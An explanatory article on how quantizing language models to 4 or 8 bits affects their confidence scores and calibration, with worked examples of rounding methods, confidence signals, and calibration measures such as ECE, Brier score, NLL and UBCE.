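# Calibration and confidence shifts in quantized language models

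## How quantization works and where a model's confidence comes from

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output, with less precision, commonly in 4 bits each instead of 16. Developers quantize models to run them on fewer or cheaper chips. OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, needs five 80-gigabyte graphics processors at 16 bits. In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues fitted a 3-bit version onto one. Accuracy often barely changes, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found it within 1% of the original for most of the quantization methods, tasks and models it covered.

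Some systems use a model's confidence as well as its answer. For example, a question-answering service might reply only when the model gives its answer a probability of at least 0.70, and pass every other question to a person. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests quantized models on questions about images, writes such a rule as g(x) ≥ γ, where g(x) is the confidence on question x and γ is the threshold. If the operator chose 0.70 by testing the original 16-bit model and then replaces that model with a 4-bit copy, answers given with 0.70 confidence may no longer be correct as often as before, even if the copy's overall accuracy is nearly the same.

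Accuracy alone cannot show whether a confidence threshold chosen for the original model will still work after quantization. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, give a hypothetical example in which the original model assigns two possible answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized copy assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. Both pick the same answer, so accuracy does not change, but a service that passes low-confidence questions to a person would now answer this one itself. Real shifts can be much smaller. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared five models at 4 and 8 bits with their originals and found that the match between confidence and correctness generally changed little. Whether a threshold still works depends on how rounding errors in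 the weights change the probabilities.

### Rounding a group of weights

The bit-width is the number of bits that store each weight. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, eight bits 256, and sixteen bits 65,536. The simplest quantizer, round-to-nearest, cuts each row of weights into groups, often of 64 or 128, and gives every group its own scale, which is the step between neighbouring levels. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compute the scale for b bits as

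scale = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

so at 4 bits the divisor is 7. Consider a group of just four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07. The largest in absolute value is 0.50, and the scale is 0.5/7 = 0.0714. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored as | Read back as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
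| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |

Memory holds only the whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole number by the scale and computes with the result at higher precision. Rounding changes each weight in the group by at most half a step, here 0.036. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so "4-bit" storage uses 4.25 bits per weight.

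Weights are quantized in groups to limit the effect of outliers. If the second weight were −5.0 instead of −0.50, the step would grow to 0.714 and the other three weights would round to zero. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but the model has to store more scales. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measured the effect of group size on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A 4-bit copy disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 50.6% of multiple-choice questions with groups of 128, and on 44.0% with groups of 32.

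4-bit models can also use different rounding rules. Khan and T space the 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights in a group. For the four weights above, this reduces the step to 0.054, but 0.12 and 0.07 then round to the same level and both become 0.094. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore behave differently, so testing one does not establish how the other behaves.

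### What GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 add

Plain rounding treats every weight alike, whatever its effect on the output. Three refinements recur in studies of quantized models.

GPTQ, developed by Frantar and colleagues, rounds weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. The goal is to keep each layer's output on a set of sample texts as close as possible to the original. For OPT-175B at 4 bits, plain rounding raised perplexity (a measure of text prediction where lower is better) from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37.

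*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced **activation-aware weight quantization**. Each weight multiplies an input, so the same rounding error does more harm where inputs are large. AWQ scales up the weights with large inputs before rounding and scales down those inputs by the same factor. In the example, doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.214. Halving that gives 0.107, so the error is 0.013 instead of 0.023.

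*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced **NF4**, or 4-bit NormalFloat, which is available in the bitsandbytes library. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero, so NF4 takes its 16 levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution, which places them closer together near zero. It scales each block of 64 weights by the block's largest absolute value. It can also quantize these scales, which reduces their storage from 0.5 to about 0.13 bits per weight.

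GPTQ and AWQ decide how to round by running a set of texts, called a quantization sample, through the model. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of web pages. AWQ takes only the average size of each input from its sample. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes AWQ less likely than GPTQ to fit the sample too closely. Plain rounding and NF4 need no texts. None of these methods targets the model's confidence, although the choice of sample can affect it.

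Papers usually call the quantization sample "calibration data" and speak of "calibrating" a quantizer. This is unrelated to calibrated confidence, which means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Yang and colleagues use both senses in one paper, selecting "calibration data" for GPTQ and then reporting calibration error. When developers say in a model card that they calibrated a 4-bit model on C4, they mean that they used C4 texts to guide the rounding, which doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are reliable.

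### From logits to a probability

A language model produces text one token at a time. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. If one option's logit is 1 higher than another's, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in its favor.

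For a multiple-choice question, Khan and T end the prompt with "Answer:", read the logits of the option letters at the next position, and apply softmax to those letters alone. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence, in the simplest of several senses of the word. Restricting softmax to the letters hides part of quantization's effect. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the letters A to D held 78.7% of the original Qwen3-0.6B's next-token probability, but only 56.7% after 4-bit rounding. The rest went to tokens that were not answers, and a confidence computed among the four letters does not reflect this change.

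Other studies score the full text of each option. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) multiply the probabilities of the option's tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36. Small shifts compound, so if quantization lowers each of these probabilities by 5%, the product falls by 14%. The letter method and the full-text method give scores on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't apply to the other.

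### From weight errors to changed probabilities

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, 0.5, 2 and −1, the four example weights give 0.42 before quantization and 0.39 after it. A real layer sums far more products, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The remaining error makes the next layer's input slightly wrong, and that layer adds errors of its own. By the end of the network, the accumulated error has shifted the logits.

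The signal-to-noise ratios that Khan and colleagues report imply a rounding error of about 0.6% of the typical weight at 8 bits and about 11% at 4 bits. But the size of the error does not determine its effect. When they replaced the 4-bit rounding error in Qwen3-1.7B with random noise of equal strength, accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 61.8% with rounding. They drew the noise only once for this model, and two draws on a smaller model differed by about five points. Even so, the result is a good reason to test the quantized copy instead of inferring its behaviour from the bit-width.

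A made-up question with four options shows what shifted logits do to a threshold.

| Option | Original logit | Original probability | Quantized logit | Quantized probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.74 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.1 | 0.07 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | −1.2 | 0.02 |

None of the logits changes by more than 0.3, and A still has the highest logit. But confidence rises above 0.70, so the service answers a question it used to hand over.

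Yang and colleagues prove that the top answer cannot change if the largest logit error is less than half the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits. The margin here is 1.0, so A remains the top answer as long as every error is below 0.5. However, errors of at most 0.3 can still move A's probability anywhere from 0.50 to 0.77. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses essentially the same condition for search systems and notes that it is hard to apply in deployment, where only the quantized model runs, so the operator knows neither the original margin nor the error.

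The shifts also vary in direction. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, including GPTQ and AWQ versions. Where the top two tokens were close enough for a small shift to matter, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it; the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%. Averages can hide such changes. The 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B that Khan and T tested gave a different answer from the original on 5.0% of the questions, but gains and losses nearly cancelled, so it scored 49.5% against the original's 49.6%. Changes in confidence can cancel in the same way, with confidence rising above a threshold on some questions and dropping below it on others.

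### What calibration means

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that answers 200 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 160 right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. If a quantized copy gives the same 200 answers with 88% confidence, its accuracy is still 80%, but it is overconfident by eight percentage points.

A mismatch can also arise when accuracy falls but confidence doesn't. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the average confidence of Qwen3-0.6B stayed at about 0.68 after plain rounding to 4 bits, while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%. The original model was already badly overconfident, which is common enough that 16-bit probabilities can't be assumed to be well calibrated. Quantization can also bring confidence closer to accuracy, as Singh and Sajjad found in some of their models.

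Even an improvement of that sort changes the effect of a 0.70 threshold. If an overconfident model becomes less confident, fewer questions clear the threshold and more go to a person. If confidence rises without any gain in accuracy, more wrong answers reach users. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets its thresholds on the same quantized model that will be deployed, because a threshold fitted at full precision may no longer hold after quantization.

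## Choosing which confidence to measure

Studies of quantized models use "confidence" for several quantities, and quantization can change one far more than another. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-bit bitsandbytes copy on school science questions. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. When they asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence, the copy's score was 21% worse than the original's, but it was only 3% worse when the models wrote out their confidence. Results for one measure may therefore be a poor guide to how quantization affects a safeguard that uses the other.

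### Five signals and how to compute them

The table lists the signals that recur in this literature. All the studies in it tested quantized models except *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), which used unquantized ones.

| Signal | How to compute it | Needs logits? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ), each token given the prompt and the tokens before it | Yes | Proskurina and colleagues |
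| Option-letter probability | exp(z_A) / Σ exp(z), summing over the letters offered | Yes | Khan and T; Khan and colleagues |
| Mean token probability | (p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ))^(1/n) | Yes | Kim and Kang |
| Yes/no probability | p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), after asking whether the answer is correct | Yes | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a confidence and read it from the reply | No | Kim and Kang; Zhong and colleagues |

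Whole-answer probability shrinks with every extra token, which biases a model toward short options. A common remedy, described by EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used program for testing language models, is to divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the option's length in bytes. The group's program reports accuracy with and without this normalization. Normalizing can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. In the model card for OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, the original LLaMA 7B scores 68% on the ARC-Easy science questions with plain sums and 52% with length-normalized ones. Normalizing also doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (2026) found that it often over-corrects and favors long answers.

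Mean token probability suits free-form answers because length alone does not lower it. The three-token answer that scored 0.36 as a product in the previous section has a mean token probability of 0.71, the cube root of 0.36. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.70 would reject the answer based on the product but accept it based on the mean.

Measuring the yes/no probability takes a second query that shows the model the question and the answer. If "yes" gets a probability of 0.30 and "no" gets 0.10, the confidence is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, even though other tokens got 0.60 of the probability. Like the option-letter probability, this measure doesn't show how much probability quantization moves to tokens outside the permitted set.

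Prompts for stated confidence vary more. Kim and Kang ask the model for a short guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right, each on its own line. Zhong and colleagues first collect alternative answers from the model, then show it these when they ask how confident it is in its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the model choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

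People who run a quantized model on their own hardware can normally read its logits, but those who use it through a hosted service may not be able to. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, note that several commercial services return no token probabilities, which often leaves only the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its repeated answers to measure.

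That agreement is measured as the share of K replies to the same question that match the most common reply. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single reply had an error-detection AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one) of 0.71. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two replies raised the AUROC to 0.84 but doubled the computation.

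### Confidence in the chosen answer and in the true answer

Each of these formulas can score either the answer the model picked or the correct answer. The two scores are the same when the model is right but can be very different when it is wrong, so studies that average one may seem to contradict studies that average the other.

Proskurina and colleagues published both for four models of about 7 billion weights, before and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. They tested the models on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short text. All figures are percentages, with the original model on the left of each arrow and the quantized copy on the right.

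| Model | Accuracy | Chosen-answer confidence | Chosen-answer confidence when wrong | True-answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.49 → 45.38 | 96.26 → 96.30 | 95.64 → 95.62 | 46.24 → 45.23 |
| OPT | 50.51 → 49.86 | 96.51 → 96.50 | 95.57 → 95.55 | 50.37 → 49.78 |
| Mistral | 61.30 → 59.77 | 96.85 → 96.89 | 95.02 → 95.13 | 61.14 → 59.73 |
| LLaMA | 56.94 → 53.71 | 96.80 → 96.48 | 95.34 → 95.13 | 56.83 → 53.69 |

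Confidence in the chosen answer hardly changed, rising slightly in BLOOM and Mistral. Confidence in the true answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all four models, and Proskurina and colleagues marked only these confidence changes as statistically significant.

True-answer confidence is also almost equal to accuracy in every row, so on this test it mostly reflects how many questions the model got right. The original LLaMA gave the correct ending an average probability of about 97.9% when it was right and 2.5% when it was wrong. These averages changed little after quantization, to 97.6% and 2.7%. But the quantized model was wrong more often, and true-answer confidence fell by about 95 points on each question that went from right to wrong. The 3.23-point drop in accuracy therefore accounts for about 3.1 points of lost true-answer confidence, which is nearly the whole fall.

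A quantized model can be both "less confident" and "overconfident" because the first term can refer to its confidence in the true answer and the second to its confidence in the answer it chose. Suppose the original model gives the correct ending 97%, and the quantized copy gives 97% to a wrong ending and 1% to the correct one. Confidence in the true answer has fallen from 97% to 1%, while confidence in the chosen answer is still 97%, even though that answer is now wrong. Across HellaSwag, LLaMA's confidence in its chosen answers exceeded its accuracy by 39.9 points before quantization and 42.8 points after. The gap also widened in the other three models, consistent with the rise in calibration error that Proskurina and colleagues report for all four.

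Zhong and colleagues use "underconfident" and "overconfident" in yet another way. They split confidence in the chosen answer by whether that answer was right, and describe quantized models as underconfident on correct answers and overconfident on incorrect ones. One of their two example graphs shows yes/no probabilities for Llama's correct answers and the other shows stated confidence for Qwen's incorrect ones, so the graphs don't establish that any single model shifts in both directions on the same signal.

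A deployed system can measure only chosen-answer confidence, because it does not know which answer is correct. True-answer confidence is useful in experiments because it shows damage even on questions the model already got wrong, but it can make a signal look better than it is. When Kim and Kang scored each dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, using the prompt that had produced the model's answer, the average score dropped from 0.73 to 0.27. Yet the reference scores were slightly better at separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.76, an advantage that no safeguard could use.

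### Why the HellaSwag confidences are so high

If a model is right half the time but gives its answers 96% confidence, that confidence is a questionable basis for a threshold. The scoring method probably explains much of the gap. Proskurina and colleagues multiply token probabilities, so an ending of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, would score about one in a million. To get 96%, they must have rescaled the products for the four endings to add up to 1. They do not describe this step or mention any correction for length.

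Proskurina and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that they did not normalize scores for length. They built their scripts on EleutherAI's program, which offers scores with and without length normalization, and report 56.94% for LLaMA on HellaSwag. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, a record of leaderboard scores, lists 77.81% for the same model with length normalization. Hugging Face also included ten solved examples in the prompt, while Proskurina and colleagues included none, but that is unlikely to account for the 21-point difference.

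Summing token log-probabilities without normalizing for length pushes confidence toward the extremes. Suppose two endings of 20 tokens have log-probabilities that differ by an average of 0.2 per token. A softmax over the averages gives the more likely ending 55%, while a softmax over the sums, which differ by 4, gives it 98%. The HellaSwag table therefore can't be used to predict how confident a system will be if it normalizes for length or reads option letters. A 0.70 threshold would also have little effect on the results in that table, since even the wrong answers average about 95% confidence.

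### The same answer under a different prompt

Changing the prompt can shift a token-based confidence much more than quantization shifted any average in that table. Kim and Kang tested five models of 7 to 9 billion weights on four question sets. They kept each model's answers fixed and measured the mean token probability of those answers after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and "Answer:", and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced the answers, which asks for a short guess and a probability. With an average of 0.149, at most about a fifth of the answers could clear a threshold of 0.70.

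The ranking of answers by token probability also changed. Token probabilities read after the bare question had an error-detection AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.76 after the full prompt. Stated confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.70, so whether it looked more useful than token probabilities depended on where Kim and Kang read the probabilities. Models of up to 72 billion weights showed the same shift.

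Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72. This is likely because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the tokens of a two-word answer get low probability even when the model would give that answer.

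Multiple-choice questions were less sensitive. When the models answered with a letter, the difference in ECE between token-based and stated confidence changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.15 on one question set and 0.34 on the other.

Confidence also depends on where an answer came from. When the model scored answers under the full prompt, those it had generated under that prompt averaged 0.19 higher than those it had generated for the same questions under a different prompt. Some systems use a small quantized model to check a larger model's answers. A threshold chosen on the small model's own answers would be too strict for this, and Kim and Kang recommend setting it on answers from the source that the system will check.

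### Stated confidence varies with the format and takes few values

Stated confidence can be measured without logits, but it depends just as much on how it is requested. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for their confidence in several formats, one of them a whole number from 0 to 100. Scores in that format had a correlation of 0.13 with scores in a second format, far below the 0.60 minimum the study had set for treating confidence as a stable property of the model.

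When a model rates an answer supplied by someone else, its stated confidence depends partly on how the answer is spelled. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer and found that stated confidence was 0.11 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alternative. It was only 0.06 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. This makes stated confidence a weak basis for having one model approve another's work.

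Stated confidences also cluster on a few values. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label movie reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. It used eight different values across the test set and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies. An operator could reject the least confident 23.6% of labels and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, or reject 39.7% and get 98.7%, but no threshold gave a result in between.

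Bunching makes the effect of quantization on written confidence hard to predict. If the quantized copy writes 90 where the original wrote 95, a threshold between the two could send more than half of the reviews to a person. Or the underlying probabilities could shift a lot while the model still writes 95.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was somewhat more informative on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. The models' answers still clustered near the top when the scale was narrowed to 60 to 100.

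Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes 95, with probabilities of 0.7 for a 9 and 0.3 for an 8 in the tens place, and 0.8 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 0 in the units place. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the confidence is 91. This is an approximation because the formula treats the two digits as independent. On the movie reviews, the formula produced 630 different values instead of eight, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. For a quantized model, it also captures shifts too small to change the written digits.

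Some replies contain no usable number, and how often this happens also depends on the format. When Kim and Kang switched from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, only 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies met their requirements, because the model often left out the label before its number. Quantization to 4 bits can also make stated confidence harder to parse, so anyone comparing models should count these failures instead of dropping them.

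### Matching the test to the safeguard

A comparison should measure the signal that the safeguard reads, using the same prompt and scoring. For the question-answering service with a threshold of 0.70, the tester sends the same questions to the original and the quantized copy through the service's own prompt and chat template, and lets each model give its own answer. The test should compute confidence with the service's code, including any length normalization, the set of permitted letters, and the treatment of replies without a readable number. The way the software groups questions can also matter. Kim and Kang had to score Qwen3.5-9B one input at a time because padding the inputs to equal length changed its scores. If the service reads stated confidence, option-letter probabilities from a public benchmark can't replace it, even if quantization barely changed them.

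## Measuring calibration before and after quantization

A tester can give the original model and its quantized copy the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring, and compare each model's confidence with how often it is right. Several measures summarize this comparison in one number, and they can disagree. Yang and colleagues compared originals with 4-bit GPTQ copies in 72 combinations of model and question set. With Wikipedia text as the quantization sample, the copies did worse in 58% of the combinations by expected calibration error and in 83% by the Brier score.

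### A table of confidence against accuracy

For every question, the tester saves each model's answer, its confidence, whether the answer was right and, where available, the probabilities of all the options. Yang and colleagues also save the raw option scores so they can compute other measures later without rerunning the models. They keep the test questions out of the quantization sample, because otherwise the rounding might suit those questions better than new ones and make the quantized model look closer to the original than it is. When models write out their answers, random sampling can make two runs of the same model differ, so Zhong and colleagues have the models pick the most probable token at every step. If the service samples at random, the tester has to run each question several times.

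The tester then groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In this made-up example, the quantized copy gets the same questions right as the original.

| Group | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Original confidence | Quantized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 500 | 475 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Middle | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
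| Least certain | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The original model is perfectly calibrated. After quantization, accuracy stays at 79% and mean confidence rises by only one point, because small drops in confidence in the two upper groups offset most of the rise in the lowest group. But the quantized model gives 60% confidence to answers that are right 45% of the time.

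### Expected calibration error and its adaptive version

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps in such a table, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b (usually called a bin), N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the bin's accuracy and conf(b) is its average confidence. The original model's ECE is 0. The quantized copy's is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. The bin with the lowest confidence holds a fifth of the answers but contributes 0.03 of the 0.05.

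ECE ignores the direction of each gap. The copy is slightly underconfident in the two upper groups and overconfident in the lowest, and that overconfidence could be a serious problem for a service that passes uncertain questions to a person. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) points out that opposite errors can also cancel inside a bin. If one bin held all of the copy's answers, its ECE would be 0.01, the difference between 0.80 and 0.79.

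A model can even have a very low ECE when its confidence is useless. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced all of an image classifier's confidence scores with a single number, its accuracy on a separate set of images. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, lower than with any of the three standard corrections they tried, and the classifier's answers did not change. In the worked example, a model that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.79 would have an ECE of 0. A service with a threshold of 0.70 would then answer every question, including the 200 on which the model is usually wrong. This is why *CALIBER* (2026) reports error-detection AUROC alongside ECE.

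ECE also considers only the chosen answer. Nixon and colleagues introduced the adaptive calibration error, which covers every option and uses ranges that contain equal numbers of predictions:

adaptive calibration error = (1 / KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

K is the number of options and R is the number of ranges. For each option k, the tester sorts the probabilities that the model gave that option across all questions and divides them into R ranges with equal numbers of questions. conf(r, k) is the average probability in range r, and acc(r, k) is the share of questions in that range for which k was the correct answer.

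This works best when the options are fixed labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In a multiple-choice test, option k is just whichever answer is in position k. With many options, most probabilities are close to zero and can obscure the errors that matter, so Nixon and colleagues also tried ignoring probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01. The result is on a different scale from ECE, so the two shouldn't be compared.

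A paper's reported calibration errors may not follow its printed formula. Proskurina and colleagues give the formula above, but the errors they report for four models on HellaSwag are within about two points of each model's average confidence in its chosen answer minus its accuracy. Averaging over all four endings would give errors roughly half as large, so they probably scored only the chosen answer. They don't state how many bins they used.

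### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score averages squared gaps and needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and z_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 0.95 confidence, a right answer costs 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. For a group of answers with the same confidence c and accuracy a, the score works out to

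a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The second term is miscalibration. The first term remains even when calibration is perfect, and it is largest when the model is right half the time. The original model therefore scores 0.1295 even though it is perfectly calibrated, and the quantized copy scores 0.1348. Miscalibration accounts for all of the 0.0053 increase. The least certain group contributes 0.0045 of that because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

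Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, averages the negative logarithm of true-answer confidence:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ_i ln p_i(correct answer)

If the tester has only the confidence c in the chosen answer, a common substitute is to score a right answer as −ln c and a wrong one as −ln(1 − c). The table shows these scores for the worked example, with the constant-confidence model for comparison.

| Measure | Original | Quantized copy | Constant 0.79 |
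|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1295 | 0.1348 | 0.1659 |
| NLL | 0.406 | 0.417 | 0.514 |

Both scores penalize the constant-confidence model because they are proper scoring rules, meaning a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge likewise found that their image classifier's NLL more than doubled when they replaced its confidences with a constant.

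However, neither score isolates calibration. A copy that makes more mistakes will usually score worse even if its confidence matches its new accuracy. This probably explains part of the disagreement in Yang and colleagues' results, since the copies were less accurate than the originals in 76% of the combinations. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image-analysis systems, recommends a proper score for comparing overall performance and a calibration error for comparing calibration alone. Chidambaram and Ge advise reporting both.

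NLL is also very sensitive to confident mistakes. The NLL of a wrong answer is 4.6 at 0.99 confidence, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. Two of the corrections that Chidambaram and Ge tested had infinite NLL because they gave some classes a probability of zero. A language model's NLL would also be infinite if it stated 100% confidence in a single wrong answer, so the tester has to cap confidence just below 1 and report the cap. The scale of Brier scores varies between papers. Some, including Chidambaram and Ge's, sum the squared errors over all options, which gives a range of 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

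### The upper bound calibration error

Zhong and colleagues measured quantized models with the Brier score and with a measure of their own, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE):

UBCE = P(wrong) × (average confidence when wrong) + P(right) × (1 − average confidence when right)

For a set of answers, this equals the average of |c_i − z_i|, the distance between confidence and outcome. Zhong and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the Brier score or ECE. It is at least as large as the Brier score because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, and at least as large as ECE because distances can't cancel the way errors inside a bin can. The proof is sound, but the Brier score or ECE can still rise when this upper bound falls.

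Consider two models that are each right on 70% of questions. One always gives 0.7 confidence and the other always claims certainty.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | UBCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Confidence 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A calibrated model can have a worse UBCE than an overconfident one. For a group with accuracy a and confidence c, UBCE equals a + c(1 − 2a). When accuracy is above 50%, UBCE falls as confidence rises, so the best score comes at a confidence of 1. When accuracy is below 50%, the best score comes at a confidence of 0.

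Zhong and colleagues' Brier scores are safer to rely on than their UBCE figures. In the 1,000-question example, UBCE rises from 0.259 to 0.274, reflecting the damage. If quantization had instead changed the three confidences to 0.99, 0.85 and 0.45, ECE would again be 0.05 and the Brier score would rise to 0.1333, but UBCE would fall to 0.226, which looks like an improvement. In Zhong and colleagues' comparisons of quantized models with originals, UBCE and the Brier score moved in opposite directions in 5 of 24 cases, all with changes of less than 4%.

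The two averages in UBCE are useful when reported separately. In the example, the copy's average confidence when right barely changes, from 0.836 to 0.833, but its average confidence when wrong rises from 0.617 to 0.676. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes MacroCE, which gives equal weight to the average errors on right and wrong answers. Any constant confidence scores 0.5 on MacroCE, so assigning full confidence to every answer brings no advantage, but a calibrated model doesn't score zero either.

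### Choosing bins

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Language models often give high confidences, so most answers fall into the last few bins and the others are nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, they gave estimates closer to the true calibration error. Nixon and colleagues found that, with these bins, rankings of correction methods depended less on the number of bins.

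ECE can also depend on which bin includes a value that falls on an edge. With five equal-width bins, the copy's confidences of 0.60 and 0.70 fall into different bins if each bin includes its upper edge, and ECE is 0.05. If each bin includes its lower edge, they share a bin, some of their errors cancel, and ECE drops to 0.02. This problem is especially likely to affect stated confidences because they cluster on round numbers. The simplest remedy for them is to give every distinct value its own bin, provided that each value has enough answers.

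Some measures avoid a fixed number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose adding bins while accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. For each of ten image classifiers, they used different measures to select one of three correction methods. Their measure led to the same selection as their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven classifiers, compared with three for standard ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a learned correction function. For the absolute gap that ECE measures, this function only has to identify whether each confidence is too high or too low, not by how much.

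### Sampling error

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts every deviation as an error. For a calibrated bin of n answers with accuracy a, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n). If the original model in the worked example answered 1,000 new questions in the same three groups, its ECE would average about 0.015. With 200 questions it would average about 0.035, and spreading those 200 answers evenly over 15 bins would raise it to roughly 0.07.

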